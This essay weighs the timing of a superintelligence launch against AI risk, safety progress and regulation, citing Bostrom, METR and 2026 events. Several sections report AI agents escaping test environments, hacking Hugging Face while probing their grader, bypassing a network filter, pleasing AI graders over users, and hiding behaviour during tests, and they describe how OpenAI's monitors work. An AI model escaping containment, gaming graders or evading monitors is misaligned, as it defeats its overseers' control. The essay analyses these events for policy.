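Bostrom's advice to develop AGI fast and then pause depends on safety work being most productive just after AGI becomes available. Researchers can then test the real system under controlled conditions, instead of studying only its predecessors, and can use it to help with the research. In Bostrom's illustrations, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available and 25% a year for the next year. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% for five years and to 2% after that. The first 16 months therefore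 remove nearly half the risk, a reduction that would take almost 13 years at 5% a year.

Suppose AGI would normally arrive in five years, and safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. If people could choose the date freely, the best plan with a starting risk of 20% or 50% would be to build AGI at once, study it for 1.3 years and then launch it. With a starting risk of 95%, the best launch date would be ten years away.

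These rates are assumptions, and changing them changes the advice. Amodei's description of current models as a gold mine of insight fits the idea that researchers learn most from the real system. But if advanced models behave well whenever they recognise a test, as the OpenAI researcher fears, researchers might learn much less in the first months with AGI. The advice also depends on someone being able to hold back a finished AGI for over a year, but Bostrom puts the front-runner's lead at a few months. He lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

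Bostrom also replaces the fixed date with a rule that responds to tests. In this version, nobody knows whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Researchers run a test each time they cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20% risk fails one test in five and a system with a 10% risk fails one in ten, so a few tests can't reliably tell them apart, though they can expose a very risky system. In the five-year example, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In some other examples it shortens the pause, because a system that keeps passing can be launched early. The benefit depends on people stopping when a system fails a test.

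### Who gains from an early launch

Averaging the best wait across people hides a conflict between the old and the young. With a 20% risk and 10% safety progress, someone with a 10% chance of dying each year would do best with an immediate launch, while someone whose yearly chance stayed at 0.5% would do best to wait more than 15 years. People in poverty or constant pain also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

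Many ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, which philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom concludes that this usually favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor are worse off and have less time to wait. An exception is the view that about 70 years make a full life and further years add little. On that view, the old have already had a full life, but a failed launch could prevent the young from having one.

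Bostrom rejects the full-life view because old people today often suffer from illness and loneliness that successful medicine would remove. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that many old people value their remaining time, but the researchers did not ask about a gamble that could also kill the patients' grandchildren. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since the young also want their parents and grandparents to live.

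### Longer lives without superintelligence

A cure for ageing might not need superintelligence. Bostrom considers a treatment that would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. With that treatment, the best time to launch superintelligence might be 50 years from now, because waiting that long would carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does today. People might reasonably favour a later launch as soon as they expected such a treatment.

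One commenter objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough is. Bostrom works through eight schedules of safety progress in detail but treats a breakthrough as a side case, although by his own account it could postpone the best launch date by decades. He replied that progress on ageing has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He takes this as another reason to hold any pause as late as possible, when the most capable medical tools would be available. It is also a reason to use existing models for ageing research now.

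### A shared risk and a certain sacrifice

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk of a launch can also stand for the share of people it is expected to kill. A commenter concluded that the simplest model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97% of people die so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because in the second the surviving 3% could have children and rebuild.

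Bostrom replied that the model only identifies when a launch raises life expectancy, and that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. The commenter answered that the more elaborate models have the same problem at lower risks. With a 50% starting risk and 5% safety progress, for example, the best time to launch is when there is still a 32% chance of killing everyone.

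Bostrom's point about inequality is a good reason to prefer sharing a risk to sacrificing some people for others. The distinction between killing people and allowing progress is harder to apply to a company that knows the risk and launches anyway. In any case, both replies rest on something other than life expectancy, so life expectancy alone isn't enough to decide whether to launch.

### What people want and whether they agree

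Surgeons normally ask the patient before operating, but Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, commented that Bostrom's analysis leaves the patient's preferences out of the decision. People want more than long and pleasant lives. They may also want their children to be happy and the world to go on, or want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from someone working out the odds.

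The mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and he doubts they would. He expects most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He also worries that policymakers will take Bostrom's calculation literally.

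Lack of consent is a strong objection to a company or government launching on its own authority. Consent is harder to use as a rule for timing, because people who never agreed to a delay would also die during it. A healthy majority could vote to wait while a sick minority died. However, those people would die of diseases that nobody imposed on them, whereas a failed launch would kill people who might otherwise have lived for decades. That difference matters greatly in medical ethics, where doctors may not risk one patient's life to save another without the first patient's permission.

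### People who do not exist yet

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom came close to the opposite conclusion by taking the impersonal view. He estimated that the stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support at least 10²³ people. Each year of delay wastes some of the stars' energy, but they will shine for billions of years. If people could use that energy for one billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years, or 1% of that time. On this view, the deaths during a delay of a few decades hardly matter compared with the size of the future at stake.

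A position between the two views gives modest weight to the future. A commenter on Bostrom's 2026 paper asked what would happen if people now alive gave up 10% of their life expectancy to make the launch safer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait before launch grows from eight months to 11 years, which cuts the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008. A person-affecting argument for haste can therefore fail even for someone who cares mostly about people now alive.

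Bostrom defended his focus on people now alive partly by pointing out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. He expects almost any politician to call worldwide infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive would live happily until death. He also argued that if earlier generations had followed the same reasoning, they would have risked everything for a remote chance of immortality.

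The AI entrepreneur Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defends speed against the argument of *Astronomical Waste*. His case has three main steps:

1. Nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years, so people should judge AI policy by its nearer effects, as they judge housing policy or a war.
2. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the planet without intelligent life. AI that killed everyone could build a civilisation of its own, so the loss would be the deaths of eight billion people and not the whole future.
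3. Those deaths must be weighed against the lives that faster medicine and growth would save.

Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. The ten-point cut would avert about 800 million expected deaths, compared with 62 million deaths during the year of delay. The one-point cut would avert about 80 million, compared with roughly 620 million deaths over the ten years. So even someone who accepts all three steps could favour a delay if it reduced the risk fast enough.

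Barnett thinks delay wouldn't lower the risk from AI, which he considers very low to begin with. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found the problems and fixed them, and he expects the same of AI. He also doesn't think narrower medical AI would be enough, because medicine depends on the wider economy. More medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, which needed an industry that could liquefy helium on a large scale.

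The history of aircraft is good evidence about AI whose failures people can survive and study, but weaker evidence about a launch that might kill everyone. Barnett's second step also requires an AI civilisation to have value of its own. He thinks sophisticated AI could have such value, but someone who doubts that AI can be conscious would count the replacement of humanity as the loss of the whole future.

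### How much more wealth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Chad Jones, the economist who modelled population decline, weighs extinction against wealth. A planner who wants the greatest total welfare decides how long to use an AI that makes everyone richer but carries the same risk of extinction every year. When the planner switches it off, people keep the wealth they have gained and the risk ends. It is best to continue as long as

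v < g/δ

where g is the yearly growth in consumption, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in that year. In Jones's main example, g is 10% and δ is 1%, so the planner should stop when v reaches 10. It starts at about 6, and rises as people get richer, because extra consumption becomes less valuable to them compared with staying alive.

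How soon it reaches 10 depends on how fast extra consumption loses value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, the planner uses the AI for 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of about 4%. Economists disagree about which assumption is closer to the truth, and that disagreement alone could lead people to very different conclusions about the pace of AI.

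Bostrom notes that much larger risks become acceptable in Jones's model if AI also lowers the death rate. A rich person may hardly notice another doubling of income, but would still gain a great deal from another 40 years of healthy life. If only life expectancy counts, doubling everyone's remaining years would justify a risk of extinction of up to 50%. Anyone who wants people to accept a large risk therefore needs to show that AI would greatly extend their lives, because greater wealth is a much weaker reason.

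## Estimating how near and how large the danger from AI is

Bostrom and Jones both assume a level of risk from AI, and the best length of delay depends heavily on that assumption. The case for caution also depends on when the danger would arrive, since slowing down this year does little about a danger that is 40 years away.

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, said there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or bring down the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls this timeline an outlier even among people who fear an AI takeover, most of whom expect the extreme risks in a few years.

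### The length of task AI can complete

The best-known evidence on nearness comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR gives AI models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. Models succeed less often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to each model's results and finds the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, which is called its 50% time horizon. A horizon of three hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person three hours, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

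*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at about seven months over the whole series since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts it at 4 to 4.5 months. Going from 16 hours to 160, about a month of work, requires 3.3 doublings, which would take ten months at the fastest of these rates and 23 months at the slowest.

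METR can measure a model's time horizon only if the model fails some of the tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so METR could say only that the model's horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

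The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizon measured for any single model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models covered most of the easier range between GPT-4 and o1, so the growth since then is more impressive because it has been on harder tasks.

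Critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains that METR tested too few people and chose them from its own contacts, and that the tasks leave little room for judgement because a computer can score them all. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that skill at software need not carry over to other work. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate.

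METR's newest results partly support the critics. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

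### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies can now measure how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic said in September that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

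Staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, which makes the trend harder to interpret. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's researchers also credited humans with most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models.

Recent evidence weakens the sceptical argument that nobody has found a twofold speed-up from AI. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read the private version of the same document and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff.

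In November METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. thezvi quotes the details in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

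Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. METR takes no payment for such work but depends on companies for access.

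METR has its own doubts, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff guessed that AI made them up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

Other figures show much less acceleration. OpenAI measures its progress since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year on its version of a similar index, about a sixth faster than the trend of 14 points for the whole frontier since late 2024. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. So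 there is now good evidence of a twofold speed-up at one company, over one year and on tasks that are easy to check, but not across the industry.

Naam's main argument concerns AI's performance on real work. He estimates that AI can complete research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success. Benchmark estimates are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if task length in real work doubled every four months, as it does on the benchmark, it would reach the present benchmark level in about 20 months. Naam thinks it is growing more slowly than that, which would widen the gap. But research may not need 80% success. An agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher days if the failures are easy to spot.

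### Forecasts of different milestones

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast within days of METR's report. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, has AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They calculated from METR's figures that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario.

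A forecast that changes this much because of one heavily redacted report could change back after the next. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Other groups give much later dates, largely for different milestones.

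| Milestone | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI | 2027 (Lifland and colleagues, November 2026) |
| AGI, in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median expert) or 2047 (median superforecaster), if it arrives before 2100 |
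| High-level machine intelligence, in AI Impacts' survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 (AI researchers, 2023) |
| Full automation of labour, in AI Impacts' survey | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 (AI researchers, 2023) |

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, before METR's findings. Its definition of AGI is demanding, because an AI that could run a research laboratory would still not meet it if it were worse than a good lawyer at calming a client. OpenAI's definition requires only that AI outperform people at most economically valuable work. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that some industry leaders already speak of AGI as arriving.

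The 2027 and 2050 forecasts could both be right if AI automates research long before it can do everything else. The AI Futures Project expects automated researchers to build much better AI quickly, in which case the forecasts conflict. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, since researchers might run short of computing power for experiments. A plan should therefore allow for dangerous AI arriving as early as 2027 or not until the 2040s.

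### Surveys of how large the danger is

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely an inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could have that result, so the second median should have been no higher than the first, and the difference in wording alone probably doubled it.

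The means were higher, at about 16% and 19%, because a minority gave very large probabilities. Wording had an even larger effect on the dates in the table. If machines can do every task better than people, they can do every occupation, yet the same group of researchers put the two milestones 69 years apart. About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and being an expert in building AI doesn't make someone an expert in forecasting disasters.

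In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave about 0.4%. Both groups answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the participants who forecast AI's progress well were not noticeably more worried than the rest.

People inside AI companies tend to give higher figures. Amodei's one-in-four estimate is for a future that goes "really, really badly", which might include a lasting dictatorship as well as extinction, and he gives no timeframe. Axios quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

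One person can give very different figures depending on which outcome they are estimating. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most people would die within ten years of powerful AI being built at 20%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future in those ten years at 46%. A newspaper could have quoted any of the three as his estimate of doom.

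Selection also affects the insiders' figures, because someone who thinks AI is harmless is unlikely to take a job in AI safety. Many of the best-known forecasters talk to one another constantly, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. Companies may also benefit from describing their products as powerful enough to be dangerous, but employees who own shares have a financial reason to play the danger down.

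### Why nobody can count past cases

Airlines can estimate the risk of a crash from records of millions of flights. Nobody has launched a superintelligence, and if a launch killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. Earlier releases of AI models are a poor substitute for such records. If companies released 100 models that each had a 3% risk of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of no catastrophe. So 100 releases of equally risky models without a catastrophe would not be enough evidence to confidently rule out risks much below 3% per release. They would also be weak evidence about the next model if it were far more capable.

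Estimates therefore rest on arguments about how AI might behave and what could stop it. Evidence can support or weaken a step in such an argument, as the incidents of 2026 do.

### AI agents that broke into outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an attack that Amodei cites in his case for pacing. METR's investigators found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that their actions seemed aimed mainly at learning how the program grading them worked. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers a week after the attack ended, when Hugging Face had already made the attack public. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. In September an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot, although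 OpenAI had paused some work and tightened its controls after the July attack.

Gebru and Bender (2026) argue in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an essay for MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, that the hacking incidents were failures of security. They object to talk of "rogue models" because it shifts responsibility from companies to their products. They are right that the companies were responsible for the faulty tests and weak barriers. But the barriers mattered because the agents looked for ways around them without anyone asking them to, which ordinary software doesn't do. The incidents are strong evidence that leading companies can't yet reliably contain their agents, or even notice quickly when containment fails.

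These escapes are much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents did little damage, people stopped them, and nothing suggests that the agents were trying to harm anyone. To cause a permanent catastrophe, AI would also have to survive attempts to shut it down and gain the means to overpower people everywhere. Suppose someone had given a 50% chance that agents would escape their limits and a 10% chance that an escape would end in permanent catastrophe, for a total of 5%. Learning that agents do escape raises the total to 10% if the second estimate stays the same. But these escapes did little damage, which is a reason to lower the second estimate, at least for agents no more capable than these.

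METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's judgement that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Newer models may not be better behaved. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, as very good at pleasing an AI grader, even when the user wanted something else.

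### A range for transition risk

Most of these estimates give the chance of a catastrophe by some date, whereas transition risk is the chance of a catastrophe if a launch takes place. Someone who gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and an 80% chance of a launch implies a transition risk of about 6% (0.05 ÷ 0.8). The launch date probably matters more than this small correction, since a launch in 2027 would have to rely on the safety methods that failed to contain agents in 2026.

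A defensible estimate of the chance that a launch in the next few years causes extinction or an equally permanent loss is 1% to 30%, with the most plausible values between 5% and 15%. The lower limit falls between the estimates of the tournament's superforecasters and its AI specialists, and the upper limit is slightly above Amodei's one in four. The 5% to 15% range covers AI Impacts' medians and Hubinger's "over 10%", and allows for means that are higher. These limits are a judgement, because no data could determine them. Someone who accepts every premise of Yudkowsky and Soares should use a figure near 100%, and someone who shares Barnett's confidence that people can correct AI's failures as they appear might go below 1%.

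The range excludes disasters from which people could recover, so the right comparison is with the hazard of permanent loss, not the hazard of collapse. These differ greatly. The tournament's AI specialists put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity at 12%, and the chance of it causing extinction at 3%.

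## Estimating what extra time would buy

Waiting makes a launch safer only if something lowers the risk in the meantime. Safety researchers can lower it by learning how to control more capable models, and legislators by making companies use what the researchers learn. Anyone can check how quickly legislation progresses by looking at the dates of laws, but the rate of safety progress is much harder to establish.

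If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, it halves every ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − g) years. The table applies this to a transition risk of 10%, the middle of the most plausible range.

| Safety progress a year | Time to halve the risk | A 10% risk after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 9.8% |
| 5% | 13.5 years | 9.0% |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 8.1% |
| 30% | 1.9 years | 4.9% |
| 50% | 1 year | 2.5% |

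Amodei thinks an extra year or two could reduce the danger greatly. If "greatly" means by at least half, he must believe each extra year could remove about 30% to 50% of the remaining danger. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the figure at 1% or less.

### How fast safety research moves

An August 2026 study in which automated AI researchers mitigated ten chosen alignment failures provides some evidence for a high rate. If AI can do this work, safety research could speed up along with everything else AI speeds up. But somebody has to notice a failure before choosing it for a study, so the study is weak evidence about failures that nobody has noticed, such as a model that behaves well only during tests.

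A new model can, however, weaken a safeguard that worked on the previous one, even while researchers are making progress on other problems. Models like OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose research cuts the risk from any given model by 30% in a year, but the next model is 25% riskier than the last. The risk of launching the newest model then falls by only 12.5% (0.7 × 1.25 = 0.875). If developers stopped improving capabilities for that year, the risk would fall by the full 30%, provided researchers could learn as much from the old model as from the new one. A slowdown can therefore speed up safety progress as well as give it more time.

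Some improvements come quickly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that the company expanded within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

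Until then OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. Much of the gain therefore came from applying a known method more widely, which a company can do only once. The alerts may also come too late if an agent can do its damage in a few minutes.

People who run alignment research don't claim to be close to finishing it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says his company is "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. Both are describing how much work remains, but neither says how quickly it is getting done, and progress could be fast even with a lot left to do.

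The blogger thezvi doubts that companies are making the right kind of progress. He thinks Amodei has to assume that competent operation and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems in practice, but he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence. If he is right, a year of patching software and watching agents could halve the risk from current models but hardly change the transition risk.

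### Learning from the dangerous system itself

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. Before then, they don't know which algorithms and architecture it will use, so their methods may not work on it. He expects this burst of progress to fade because researchers will solve the easiest problems first. The remaining problems might require fundamental research or an AI built quite differently.

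OpenAI's security tests in the autumn of 2026 give this idea some support. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and used these and other weaknesses to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI could then repair the weaknesses. Less capable agents would probably have found fewer of them.

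The same tests show why the burst might not come. Researchers can study a dangerous system safely only if they can contain it, and these agents got out of environments that OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening. If researchers suspect a model is misaligned, people or weaker models would also have to check its contributions to alignment research, and that checking could become the slowest step.

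The world could also become more dangerous once AGI is near. Bostrom mentions the spread of new biological weapons, swarms of autonomous drones and a higher risk of a major war. When he doubles the death rate during the pause, the best pause is only slightly shorter, though he notes that a greater danger would shorten it more.

A defensible range for the rate of safety progress before AGI exists is 2% to 30% a year, with the most plausible values around 10%. The upper limit is based on accepting Amodei's claims, and the lower limit is slightly more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares's view. The middle reflects quick fixes to known failures, offset by new models that are harder to monitor and by safety work that may not carry over to superintelligence. Like the range for transition risk, these figures are a judgement, because nobody has measured the risk and so nobody can measure how fast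 it falls.

### How fast AI laws take effect

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and negotiators added these rules before the Act became law in August 2024. Its requirements take effect in stages. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late.

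New York's RAISE Act, which covers frontier AI developers, was introduced in March 2025 and passed the legislature in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes. The version the legislature passed would have taken effect 90 days after signing. The changes moved the effective date to January 2027 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

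| Rules | Proposed | Original date | Current date | Proposal to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| EU, high-risk uses | April 2021 | August 2026 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU, high-risk AI in regulated products | April 2021 | August 2027 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | March 2026 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |

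If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 45-fold in the 22 months that the RAISE Act took. A similar California law, SB 53, went from introduction to force in about a year, or almost two years counting from a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

None of these laws limits how fast a company may improve its models. RAISE and SB 53 mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A law like the one Amodei proposes would be more contentious, and an agency would still have to choose the capability thresholds after it passed.

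Legislators can move much faster in a crisis. In September 2008 the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to rescue the banks, and Congress passed the law within two weeks, although the House of Representatives voted down an earlier version. A frightening but survivable AI accident might have the same effect. That possibility is a reason to draft a bill beforehand, but relying on it would be a poor plan because the first serious accident might not be survivable.

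Laws also reduce risk in steps, as each one comes into force. If a law that cuts the transition risk from 10% to 8% will take effect in two years, a one-year delay gains none of that reduction, while a two-year delay gains all of it. A pause meant to give Congress time to act therefore needs to last until the law is in force, which on this record means at least a year or two.

The AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, which would leave enough time for almost any law. According to Axios' *First look*, the group wants the United States and China to agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and several companies in several countries to build up to superintelligence over perhaps a decade. Companies would share everything except their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders could check their work. The group concedes that Congress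 is gridlocked and that the people it is advising probably won't listen.

### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed themselves down five times between July and December 2026, though for much shorter periods. Most of these slowdowns affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The last one affects pre-training, the earlier and more expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a vast body of data.

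| Slowdown | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research, customer products | Two weeks, but until 28 August for its largest planned run |
| Anthropic, August | Its riskier training environments and external cybersecurity evaluations | Training in less risky environments | Several weeks |
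| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Work with less capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The planned October release | Development of a successor | Shelved, with GPT-6.2 Astra released in November |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next flagship model | Smaller research projects | At least six weeks, until January |

OpenAI began stopping work immediately after the July attack, before the two-week pause. It blocked frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. It used the time to isolate risky programs from each other and from the internet, remove shared services an agent might exploit, and expand its monitoring. It moved safety research into the new environments first. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI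 training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products continued throughout. OpenAI said it intended to involve outside organisations, but named none that had checked the pause or the repairs.

On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI described these improvements, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused again. It resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). During the pause it blocked internet access, ran its breakout tests and fixed the flaws they exposed. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version.

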